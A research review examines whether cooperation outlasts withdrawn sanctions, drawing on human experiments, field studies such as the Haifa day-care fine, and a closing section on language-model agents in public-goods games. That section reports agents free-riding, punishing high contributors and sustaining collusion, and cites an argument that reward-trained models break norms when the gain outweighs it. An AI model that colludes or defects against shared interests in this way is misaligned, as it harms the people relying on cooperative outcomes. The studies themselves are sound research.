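*The not so gentle push* (d'Adda, Capraro and Tavoni, 2015), a working paper, states that 78 percent of the rebate's effect and 82 percent of the minimum's effect persisted in the second dictator game, but its estimates imply about 40 and 29 percent. The larger figures seem to be the sizes of the after-effects, 0.78 and 0.83 on a ten-point scale, misread as percentages. As soon as the minimum ended, more than a third of the people who had been subject to it gave nothing.

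d’Adda and colleagues also tried the same four measures with a target of 10 percent instead of half. These did not significantly raise gifts at the time, and none had a significant after-effect. Having been subject to a rule was therefore not enough to make people more generous later. They seem to have used the amount they had just given as a starting point for the next decision, which is closer to a habit than to a norm. The effect also appeared only when the second game was the same as the first, and it has been measured for only one decision.

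### What people hear when a sanction ends

Posten and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on how a sanction should end, testing whether an authority can keep people cooperating by saying that it is removing the sanction because it trusts them. They had in mind cases such as Denmark, whose government lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in 2021 while expressing trust in its citizens.

A total of 2,823 Americans took part in five online studies between 2021 and 2024. They played in groups of four, and each player received ten tokens a round. A token was worth 3 to a player who kept it, while a contributed token was worth 2 to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 80 a round. If nobody contributed anything, each earned 30. A player who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 90.

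Everyone played a round with a sanction, then a round without it. The experimenters told some participants that they had removed the sanction because they trusted "that most people invest sufficiently." They told others that they did not trust most people to do so, and gave a third set no reason. The computer formed new groups each round, and nobody learned any results until the end.

The studies covered all three kinds of punishment.

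- Central punishment (Study 1, 604 people). A random draw selected one member of each group, who lost 1.6 tokens for every token withheld. With a one-in-four chance of selection, the expected fine was 0.4 per withheld token, while withholding it gained 1, so the fine was too weak to deter a selfish player.
- Third-party punishment (Study 2a, 606 people). A player from outside the group could take up to 15 tokens from each member.
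- Peer punishment (Study 3, 610 people). One randomly chosen member could punish the others.

The average gain of 25 percent from the statement of trust did not depend on one kind of punishment. In each of the three studies, people who heard the statement contributed significantly more in the second round than people who heard no reason. Contributions did not differ significantly between people who heard no reason and people who heard a statement of distrust (p-values between 0.74 and 0.92).

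The message had its weakest effect after central punishment, where it explained about 1 percent of the variation in how contributions changed, compared with 4 to 5 percent after the other two sanctions. Such a message may therefore have less effect when an authority drops an automatic fine than when it ends punishment by individuals. However, Posten and colleagues tested the sanctions in separate studies, so the difference may have other causes.

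Participants might also have contributed more to please the experimenters, who had just said something nice about them. In Study 2b, with 400 more people, the decision to end the punishment came instead from the participant who had the power to punish. A statement of trust from that participant also raised contributions compared with no explanation, so the effect is less likely to depend on an experimenter's standing.

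Study 4 compared trust with continued enforcement. Its 603 participants played three rounds, and all of them faced peer punishment in the first. In the second round, some still faced punishment, while the others no longer did and heard a statement of either trust or distrust. People who heard the statement of trust contributed about as much as those who still faced punishment, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

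In the third round, nobody faced punishment. The people who had just lost it were given no explanation, and the others heard nothing new. Those who had heard the statement of trust a round earlier still contributed significantly more than both other groups. People who had faced punishment twice contributed about as much as people who had faced it once and then heard that the experimenters distrusted them.

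### Why the trust message worked, and for how long

Posten and colleagues argue that the message is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who hear that an authority trusts the group expect others to cooperate, and conditional cooperators then do so themselves. In every study, people who heard the statement of trust reported more trust in the other players. Mood did not follow the same pattern as contributions, so the message probably didn't work just by cheering people up.

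The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the message works. Participants rated their trust after choosing their contributions, and someone who has just contributed generously may say that others are trustworthy to justify it. In the studies of third-party and peer punishment, trust in others accounted for the difference between hearing the statement of trust and hearing no reason, but in the study of central punishment it did not.

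The message may also have reminded people of a norm. By saying that most people invest "sufficiently", the experimenters implied that there is a proper amount to invest and that most people reach it. Posten and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest comparing their message with an explicit statement of the norm. If the reminder explains the message's effect, an authority could announce that the rule still applies without claiming to trust people when it may not.

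The experiments also lack a never-sanctioned control, so they can't measure an after-effect. The same words might raise contributions just as much in a group with no history of sanctions, since Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's appeal raised contributions in such a group.

Players in this game also gained fairly little by free-riding. A player who free-rode on three full contributors earned 90 instead of 80, an increase of one eighth. In Fehr and Gächter's game, the same choice raises earnings by more than a third. A sentence about trust may not be enough when people can gain that much more by ignoring it.

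The greatest uncertainty is how long the message's effect would last. People in these studies never saw what others had contributed, so seeing others free-ride could not make them doubt the message. In most real groups, members would soon find out whether their trust was justified. If they match others' contributions only in part, as the students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment did, contributions will fall short of what the message led them to expect, and the gain from the message should shrink from round to round.

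The gain might still take a while to disappear. Players could check Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's appeal against what others gave, and the appeal kept contributions well above those in the control group for ten rounds. But the experimenters kept repeating it, and contributions still declined. Posten and colleagues, by contrast, made their statement once and followed its effect for only one more round.

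## Whether field results and longer periods differ

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two and used a rule that was new to the players. Outside the laboratory, people live with a sanction for weeks or years, so they have time to learn how strictly the authority applies it. They can also change things that the games don't include, such as when they leave work or which appliances they own. Field studies can cover these longer periods, but comparable people who never faced the sanction become harder to find as the period grows.

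### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known field study of withdrawing a sanction concerns parents who collected their children late from day care. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and parents rarely came after 4:30. The contract with parents did not mention lateness, and a teacher stayed with any child whose parent was late.

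For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was added to the monthly bill and went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed. It was small next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, but it would have paid for at least half an hour of babysitting, which cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres cancelled the fine with another notice, which gave no reason. The other four centres never had a fine. The table shows average late arrivals per centre per week.

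| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined centres | 8.0 | 12.3 (fine in force) | 18.5 (fine in force) | 18.7 |
| Control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after the fine ended. All six fined centres ended with more late arrivals than they started with, and none of the four controls did. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of a random draw picking exactly those six centres would have been 1 in 210. Gneezy and Rustichini left out two further centres with incomplete records. Most parents were still punctual. Based on about 34 children per centre and five days a week, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent of all pick-ups to 11 percent.

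This is a negative after-effect, measured against a randomly chosen control group over the same weeks, a comparison few laboratory studies can offer. But laboratory experimenters usually ask whether cooperation outlasts a sanction that worked, and the Haifa fine had failed to improve punctuality even while it was in force. The final weeks show only that punctuality did not recover within a month of the fine's removal, so they are poor evidence about what happens when an effective fine ends.

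### A price, or a piece of information

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and accept that their data can't show which of the main two is right. The one that gave the paper its title is a form of crowding-out. In this account, parents first saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like.

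This explanation doesn't fit the final weeks well, because parents should have gone back to treating the teacher's time as a favour once the price was gone. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They find some support in another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who were promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who heard nothing about payment for answers. A tiny payment evidently has a different effect from no payment, but no one in that experiment is described as losing a payment they had been receiving.

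The other explanation is that the fine gave parents new information, which need not have changed their motives. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they were late too often. It might have excluded the child. When the centre introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that this was the worst they had to fear.

In an invented example, a parent values an extra half-hour at 15 shekels and thinks being late carries a 1 percent chance of the child's exclusion, which would be as bad as losing 3,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late is 30 shekels, so the parent comes on time. Once the parent concludes from the fine that exclusion won't happen, being late costs only the 10-shekel fine and is worth it. When the centre cancels the fine, being late costs nothing, and the parent has no reason to fear exclusion again.

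This explanation accounts for the final weeks without assuming an extra norm. It also fits the gradual rise in lateness, since parents would have needed a few weeks to check that nothing worse than the fine followed. Gneezy and Rustichini mention a third possibility, that lateness continues once it is common because one more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who has to stay anyway.

How to undo the harm depends on which explanation is right. If the centre had revealed how lenient it was, a believable threat of exclusion could restore punctuality. If parents had stopped feeling obliged to the teacher, the threat might get them to come on time without restoring that feeling.

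The way the fine ended also matters. Parents who asked about the cancellation were to be told that the fine had been a trial and its results were being evaluated. They could reasonably have expected it to return, and they had no reason to think the centre now wanted to rely on their goodwill. Nobody knows whether an explanation or a statement of trust, like the one Posten and colleagues tested, would have changed the outcome.

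### Other fines on lateness and breach of contract

Fining parents who pick up their children late does not always backfire. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2015) describes a fine that the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced in January 2013 at its 32 after-school centres. The average number of late pick-ups per month fell by more than 40 percent.

Deschamps and Pénin point to three differences from Haifa. The town spent a year designing the sanction with a working group that included parents and staff. It justified the fine by the burden that lateness put on staff, not by the cost to the town, which was only about 9,000 euros a year. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

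Under the information account, the important feature would be the possibility of exclusion, because parents in Asnières had no reason to think a small payment was the worst that could happen. The consultation and the appeal to consideration for staff fit the price account better. The town introduced these measures together and at all its centres, so nobody can tell which one mattered, or how much lateness would have changed without the fine. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pick-ups, and the children were older than those in Haifa. The figures cover the period when the fine was in force, so they don't show what would happen if the town dropped it.

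In an online survey that presented the Haifa situation as a story, participants said they would be late less often under a fine and would return to their earlier behaviour once it was removed. A parallel survey about declaring income for tax showed the same pattern, and neither survey showed much sign that fines had displaced social motives. These answers match the view that people follow present incentives. However, people may be bad at predicting how a fine would change their sense of obligation, particularly over several weeks.

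Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) tested the price account with real work in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. Participants accepted a contract to perform a task and received their pay in advance. Anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some faced no penalty, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and others had to pay the partner in proportion to the extra work.

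Average performance was the same in all three conditions, so the fines did not increase breaches overall, whereas the fine in Haifa had increased lateness. But a fine made breaking the contract more common among people whom a separate measure classed as caring about others' payoffs, and less common among more selfish people.

In a fourth condition, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner. Since the partner got nothing for the extra work, participants could hardly think of the fine as buying the right not to do it. This time the fine made the more considerate people keep to the contract more often. Kornhauser and colleagues take this as causal evidence that a fine does harm when people can see it as a price.

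Their result does not fit the Haifa case neatly. The fines there went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got no extra money. If parents thought they were inconveniencing the teacher, the fine resembled the payment to the experimenter and should have made considerate parents more punctual. The price account therefore holds only if parents saw the centre, not the teacher, as the other party to the bargain. Their experiment also compared people under different rules and did not take a fine away, so it is evidence about why a fine can fail but not about why the failure would last.

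### A weak rule in Colombian villages

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis 1999), often cited alongside the day-care study, tested a weakly enforced environmental rule on 112 villagers in rural Colombia who depended on local forests. They played in groups of eight. In each round, each player chose how many months a year, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, which benefited the collector but damaged everyone's water supply. The group earned the most if everyone spent one month. Purely selfish players would each have spent six and earned about a quarter as much.

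After 8 to 11 ordinary rounds, five groups were told that nobody could collect for more than one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and an inspected player lost 100 points for every month over the limit. The expected fine was 6.25 points per extra month. At that level, a selfish player would still break the limit, but would collect for five months instead of six.

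The villagers had averaged 4.3 months before the rule. Their average fell below 2 in the first round under it, but was back at 4.1 by the last three rounds. Nine other groups had no rule and could talk for three minutes between rounds. Their average fell from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there.

Cardenas and colleagues kept the rule in force until the end of the session, so their experiment provides evidence about how people behave under a weak sanction but could not measure what happens after it is withdrawn.

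Even as evidence of crowding-out, the study by Cardenas and colleagues can also be interpreted another way. They measured concern for the group by how far each villager's choice fell below the most profitable one, given what the others had done. This gap averaged 3.2 months before the rule and 1.7 in the last three rounds under it. By then the gap had almost vanished in every group except one, which was unusually cooperative.

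But the gap can shrink either because people collect more or because the most profitable choice falls, and here it was mostly the second. Adding the gap to the villagers' actual choices puts the most profitable choice at about 7.5 months before the rule and 5.8 at the end, while the villagers collected about as much as before. They may have lost some goodwill and the fine made up for it, or they may have kept all their goodwill and ignored a fine worth about 6 points a month in a game that paid nearly 400 a round.

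Average earnings fell from 403 points in the last three rounds before the rule to 366 in the last three under it. Players who exceeded the limit by about three months would have lost roughly 20 points a round in fines, which accounts for about half of this fall. No groups continued without a rule or conversation as a comparison, so ordinary decay could also have contributed, and some of the sudden improvement at the start may have been a restart effect.

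Removing the rule would have helped to show whether the villagers had permanently lost their goodwill or had been ignoring the fine. They should have started collecting far more once the fine was gone if they had lost their goodwill, but changed very little if they had been ignoring it.

### Forest games in which the incentive ended

Later experiments with forest users did include that final stage, although most used payments rather than sanctions. A payment is less likely to suggest that the authority distrusts people. But someone who cooperates for money loses a reason to continue when the money stops, just as someone who cooperates to avoid a fine does when the fine is removed.

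In the largest of these experiments, 1,200 villagers from Bolivia, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda played a game about cutting trees in a shared forest. They were in 150 groups of eight, and each person could cut up to ten trees a round. The first eight rounds had no special rules. In the next eight, some groups could earn a bonus, some could talk before each round, and some could do both. The last eight again had no special rules. Everyone in a group received the same bonus, which was certain if nobody cut any trees and became less likely the more the group cut. The table shows the average number of trees each person cut per round.

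| | Before | Change during the measure | Change after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 3.60 | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Conversation | 3.45 | −0.87 | −0.67 |
| Bonus and conversation | 3.45 | −1.66 | −0.80 |

People cut fewer trees after the bonus ended than before it began, which is the opposite of what lasting crowding-out would produce. About a quarter of the bonus's effect lasted, compared with three quarters of the effect of conversation. Relative to their starting levels, groups that had both the bonus and conversation cut 0.14 fewer trees afterwards than groups that had only talked. The bonus therefore reduced later cutting by about 0.15 trees per round whether or not people had talked. The lasting effect of the bonus alone was not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole groups instead of individual decisions.

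The effects of conversation may have lasted better because conversation was withdrawn less completely. After the experimenters stopped people from talking, people could still keep to what they had agreed. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment could likewise keep following the moral appeal after it ended.

In the groups with a bonus, people who had said beforehand that they trusted others in their community kept more of the improvement. Perhaps they saw others' cooperation as a sign of goodwill, while less trusting people attributed it to the money.

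No group in the experiment played all 24 rounds without a measure. Cutting rose gradually within each stage, so without the bonus people might have ended up cutting more than they did at the start. The table would then understate the bonus's lasting effect. But a restart effect at the beginning of the last stage could have made the lasting effect look larger than it was.

Hoenow and Kirk (2018), in *Introducing and Terminating External Incentives*, tested a sanction and a reward in a game with small-scale farmers in Namibia. The farmers chose between clearing new fields in a forest and staying on their old ones. For part of the game, some faced a fee for clearing and others received a reward for staying. The increase in cooperation persisted after the fee ended. After the reward ended, cooperation declined, but not significantly.

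Cooperation also rose over time among farmers who had never faced either incentive, so some of the lasting improvement after the fee may have come from practice at the game. This makes the fee result weaker evidence that enforced cooperation lasts than it appears on its own. Because cooperation usually declines over time, a researcher without a control group could easily have missed this rise.

*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on crowding-out with 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Everyone played two donation games with real money, in random order. In one game, donors received a private benefit that grew with the donation up to a threshold. People who gave more than the threshold in the game without the benefit gave 13 percent less in the game with it. Donating beyond the threshold earned them nothing extra in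 either game, so Lancker and colleagues conclude that the benefit had made giving itself less satisfying.

Giving dropped a lot when people played first without the incentive and then with it, but there was no strong drop in the opposite order. Lancker and colleagues infer that the effect largely disappears once the incentive is removed. But the difference between the two games would also have been small if the incentive had permanently reduced people's generosity, because those who met it first would have given less in both. Comparing how much people gave in the game without the incentive, depending on whether they had already met it, would separate these possibilities.

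Vorlaufer and colleagues (2023) found no effect six years after an incentive scheme ended. Lancker and colleagues consider their own result closer to this one than to those of three studies, including the Haifa study, in which crowding-out persisted. Evidence from incentive schemes matters because games leave out people's need for what a real forest provides. A family paid not to cut trees may need to start cutting again when the payments stop, even if it has come to care about the forest.

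### Electricity savings that lasted twelve years

The longest-lasting effect of a temporary measure comes from Brazil, where millions of people were subject to electricity quotas for nine months. Costa and Gerard (2021), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimate that the programme reduced household electricity use by 23 percent, and that half of this reduction persisted for at least 12 years. Economists use the term hysteresis for an effect that persists after its cause is gone.

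An effect of about 11 percent after 12 years contrasts with the public goods game, where most of the gain can vanish within ten rounds. Duration may partly explain the difference, since nine months is long enough to form habits. The two situations also differ in what people gain by going back to their old behaviour.

A player who stops contributing to a shared pot is better off immediately, but a household that goes back to using more electricity pays a higher bill. If a family gets rid of a second freezer to stay within its quota and finds that it can manage without one, it has good reason not to buy another when the quota ends, even if it cares nothing about the national power supply. The same applies to a household that has bought a more efficient appliance or learned which devices use the most power. Such savings can last without a norm of restraint or even a habit.

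The day-care fine might have had a similar effect if it had worked. Parents who had changed their working hours or arranged for a neighbour to help would probably have kept arriving on time for a while after the fine ended. Laboratory games do not allow such changes, so they may underestimate how long behaviour lasts in daily life after enforcement ends. Because people can make these changes in the field, lasting effects there are weak evidence that enforcement has changed their values.

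### States, empires and diplomats

Some researchers have looked for effects of enforcement that last for generations by comparing people whose ancestors lived under different states. Because they can't assign people to states at random, the best they can do is compare people from either side of an old border, who probably had much in common before the border existed.

Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017) studied the Kuba Kingdom, founded in Central Africa in the early 17th century. It had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and chieftaincies with less developed institutions. People from the kingdom had weaker norms of rule-following than people from just outside it, and were more inclined to cheat for money. In *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, a Cato Institute research brief, the researchers describe this as consistent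 with the state crowding out people's internal norms.

The Habsburg Empire seems to have left a more favourable legacy. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared Eastern European communities on either side of its former border. These communities have shared the same formal institutions for about a century. People on the formerly Habsburg side still trust the courts and police more, and both are less corrupt there. The researchers repeated the comparison using made-up borders, and the results supported a genuine Habsburg effect.

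The two findings can both be true because the Kuba study measured whether people follow rules when they could gain by cheating, while the Habsburg study measured how people and officials deal with each other in public institutions. Good courts might make people trust judges more while giving them less need to teach their children to be honest. Trust in courts can also sustain itself without anyone having internalized a norm. If people expect a fair hearing, they have less reason to offer bribes, and officials have less opportunity to take them.

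A border comparison can show that a whole political order had lasting effects, but it can't isolate the effect of enforcement. The Kuba state also provided public goods, and both regions have since lived under other governments. People may also have moved towards the state that suited them. Neither study can show what would have happened if a ruler had stopped punishing people but changed nothing else.

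Diplomats offer a quicker test, because they take their norms to a place with different enforcement. In 2007 the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel published a study of United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity protected them from having to pay parking fines. Diplomats from more corrupt countries accumulated more unpaid violations. That may reflect norms from home, but governments also choose whom to send, and corruption in a country is only a rough measure of how strictly people there have to follow rules.

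In 2002, the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent. Differences among diplomats that had persisted after they moved abroad hardly mattered once there was a real penalty. But the drop doesn't show whether diplomats would have kept paying if the city had later lost that power.

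## How far the human results apply to AI agents

Experimenters can run the same AI agents hundreds of times, with and without a sanction, which they can't do with an empire or a day-care centre. Researchers have begun to do this with language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving them the rules of a game as text and letting them choose each round. They have mostly studied sanctions that stay in force, and no published experiment seems to have introduced a sanction among such agents and then withdrawn it. Predictions about what happens after withdrawal therefore have to be based on related evidence and on whether the mechanisms found in people could operate in a language model at all.

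### Sanction games with language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it among that group's members. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The prompts gave the agents no goal. The table includes figures from an earlier experiment in which people faced the same choice.

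| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two cooperated less. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that nothing there enforced cooperation, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

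These figures don't show how much the sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose which group to join and cooperative models may have preferred the one with sanctions. The o3-mini agents always chose sanctions and still contributed only about half their tokens. Agents also won't necessarily adopt a sanction that would help them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a shared fishery wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down.

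In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) imposed the sanction instead, using Herrmann and colleagues' game and six sizes of an older open model, Qwen 2.5. In the last round, groups with peer punishment contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less than groups without it. Among people, punishment raises contributions by about 12 tokens. At three of the six sizes, the agents punished high contributors more than low ones, which may explain why punishment didn't help. Teo's software counted some unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than Teo reported.

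Newer models respond to enforcement more strongly. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026, *Avalon-M1*) trained a model to work in teams under a shared reward and tested it in a public goods game at ten points during training. The agents contributed 94 to 97 percent of their tokens throughout when the game had a punishment stage, compared with 31 to 81 percent when it didn't. Contributions without punishment were about 50 percent at the end of training. In 71 percent of runs in the later tests without punishment, no agent contributed in the final round.

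*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in social dilemmas. All six defected when the game was played once with no added mechanism, whether or not they reasoned first. Cooperation rose most when the agents could hand their decision to a mediator or sign binding contracts that set payments between them based on their actions. A contract that makes a defector pay the others works much like a fine.

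Sanctions don't deter every agent, though. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of agents running on Grok models, where agents could report crimes such as theft and arson and have the offender sanctioned. In one of their studies, a sanctioned agent typically offended again after about an hour of simulated time. But one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so the result mostly reflects that agent's behavior.

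### What happens when an incentive ends

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) switched off punishment at step 15 of a simulated shared-resource game, and cooperation collapsed. This came close to the missing experiment, but the agents followed fixed rules, including one for copying whoever earned more. The researchers used the test to check that their simulation matched human findings before adding language models, and did not report repeating it with those models.

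*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), an older experiment, withdrew incentives from simple learning programs. Two programs played each other thousands of times. Each had one adjustable number, which set its probability of cooperating and moved in whichever direction earned more. A third program, the planner, could reward or punish them, and it began by rewarding cooperation. Once both players usually cooperated, the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and punished the rare defection instead, because this required smaller incentives overall.

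After 4,000 episodes, the experimenters turned the planner off and let the players continue. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that one or both players learned to defect again in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which defecting is better only against a cooperator. Cooperation lasted in the third game, the stag hunt, which is a coordination game like the one described earlier. With the payoffs used, cooperating is better whenever the other player is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate, and the planner had raised the probability well above that.

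The equilibrium argument predicts this result, and these players had no goodwill, norms or opinions of each other that could have produced it instead. The view about present incentives therefore carries over to AI agents most easily of the three.

Language models don't perfectly follow game theory's predictions. Zarov and colleagues tested a stag hunt in which at least six of eight agents had to cooperate. The share cooperating fell from 98 percent early in training to 56 percent at the end, although full cooperation was still an equilibrium. Models also differ in how they treat a known last round. Teo's models almost never cut their contributions in that round, whereas the agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) became steadily less altruistic as the end approached.

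### Whether copies need to guess each other's motives

The discounting principle matters only to someone who is unsure why others cooperate. Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set during training), so an agent that knew it was playing copies of itself could in principle work out what they would do without a fine by considering what it would do itself. The fine would then do little to obscure their reasons for cooperating.

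Agents don't seem to reason this way by default. All the players in Zarov and colleagues' stag hunt shared one set of weights, yet they wrote at length about whether the others would take the risk of cooperating. They had some reason to be unsure, because the same model can give different answers to the same question and each agent has its own history. In one run, four of the eight players cooperated. But the players were unsure about what the others would choose, and discounting also requires uncertainty about the others' motives.

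Knowing that the others are copies could even make a fine more harmful to trust. In the earlier example of true cooperators and opportunists, suppose the three other players are all the same type, but the player doesn't know which. Seeing all three cooperate once without a fine raises the probability that they are true cooperators from 0.50 to 0.999. With a fine, it rises only to 0.66. If one of them free-rode, the probability would fall to zero for all three, whereas among people only that player would be revealed as an opportunist.

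Agents from different firms may run on different models with different instructions, so their motives are uncertain, much as people's are. An experimenter could truthfully tell some agents that they are playing copies of themselves and others that they are playing different models, then compare the two groups. Asking the agents what they expect others to contribute, both before and after a fine ends, would show whether the fine had changed their beliefs.

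The agents would also have to revise those beliefs during the game. Teo's largest model responded to what it was told others would contribute, adding between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, which is close to what people do. Yet from round to round, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens. Teo concludes that the models did not update their beliefs during the game. The lack of decline also affects the comparison, because many positive after-effects in people partly reflect falling contributions in the control groups that were never sanctioned. A sanction can't prevent such a decline in a model whose contributions don't fall.

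### Habits in a model with fixed weights

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people who learn to cooperate by default in situations where it benefits them carry that default into situations where it doesn't. A language model's weights are normally fixed while it is in use, so it can acquire such a default only from its context (the text it reads before each choice) or from further training.

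AI agents can form a default from what is in their context. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) withdrew a reward rather than a sanction. Pairs of agents continued the behaviour it had encouraged in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes, depending on the model, but in none after the experimenter wiped their memory. How long such a default lasts may therefore depend on how much of the earlier play the agents can still read. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed agents only the previous five rounds. If the sanctions in that game had ended after round 8, the agents would have seen only rounds without sanctions by round 14.

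A default acquired in training could last far longer than a human habit. Participants in McAuliffe and colleagues' experiments became less generous by their second session. A model with fixed weights, however, begins each new conversation with the same tendencies, no matter how often it gained from free-riding in the last one. But if training continues without the sanction, the model may learn to defect, as Baumann and colleagues' players did in the prisoner's dilemma.

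It is less clear that training under enforcement would produce a cooperative default. Zarov and colleagues' shared reward, which is not a sanction, did not produce steady cooperation. Contributions without punishment rose from 49 percent to 81, fell to 31, and ended at 51. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training by reward can only teach an AI model to treat breaking a norm as a loss to weigh against the gain, so the model will break the norm whenever the gain is larger. That may be right, but it doesn't sharply distinguish AI models from people. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, people also weigh an internalized norm against material payoff and break it if the payoff is large enough.

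An experimenter could measure a trained habit by training two copies of a model on the same game, one with fines and one without, then fixing their weights and having both play games without fines. Some of these games should be unfamiliar, to show whether the models had learned a general tendency or just how to play one game. The experimenter could test habits formed in context separately, by varying how many of the fined rounds the agents could still read.

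### Whether there is a motive to crowd out

A fine can crowd out a motive only if the agent already has one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that experimenters often supply the agent's goal themselves, for instance by telling it to end the game with as many units as possible. An agent given that goal has no goodwill for a fine to crowd out. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the agents followed assigned strategies. An agent that cooperates because its prompt tells it to will presumably keep cooperating as long as the prompt stays the same.

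Some models contribute without being told to. In Teo's last round, the model with 7 billion parameters (a measure of size) gave 15.6 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 13.6 with it. The lower contribution could reflect crowding-out while a sanction is in force, but punishing high contributors would also reduce contributions.

Teo also varied the name of the sanction while keeping its cost the same. This comes close to testing the idea that a fine makes people treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid. If that idea applied to agents, they should have contributed less when the sanction was called a "fee" than when it was called a "punishment". The largest model did contribute less (5.5 tokens compared with 8.0), but the 7-billion-parameter model contributed more (16.0 compared with 12.6). There was no consistent pattern across model sizes.

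A proper test would begin with a model that contributes without sanctions when its prompt gives it no goal. After a period with a fine, the experimenter would tell the agents exactly what the others were going to contribute, so that expectations could not differ, and compare them with agents that had never faced a fine. A one-off gift to a stranger would be a useful second measure. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defect from the start and mostly cite their own payoff. For models like these, the experiment could find little crowding-out, because there would be almost no voluntary cooperation for the fine to displace.

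### Using human data to predict AI behaviour

The best reason to use human data is that language models learn from human writing, and some have reproduced human choices well. Teo cites work in which GPT-4 matched the spread of people's decisions in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. Human experiments have also exposed mistakes that would be just as easy to make with AI agents, such as treating a restart effect as a lasting benefit.

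But models differ from each other by more than most sanctions change people's contributions. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 13 tokens more than o1-mini in the same game, nearly twice the largest after-effect that Lefebvre and Stenger measured. A forecast based on human averages would be badly wrong for at least one of these models. Much of what happens after a sanction ends also depends on a human group's mix of free-riders and conditional cooperators, which a group of identical agents lacks. Even a model that closely matches human results may be reproducing people's known behaviour in the public goods game from its training data, and it might behave quite differently in an unfamiliar task, such as negotiating for a firm.

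Human results are therefore more useful for choosing which experiments to run on AI agents than for predicting the results. Running agents is much easier than recruiting the 2,048 people a decisive human experiment would need, so researchers could repeat the full design for each new model, including both controls that never face sanctions.
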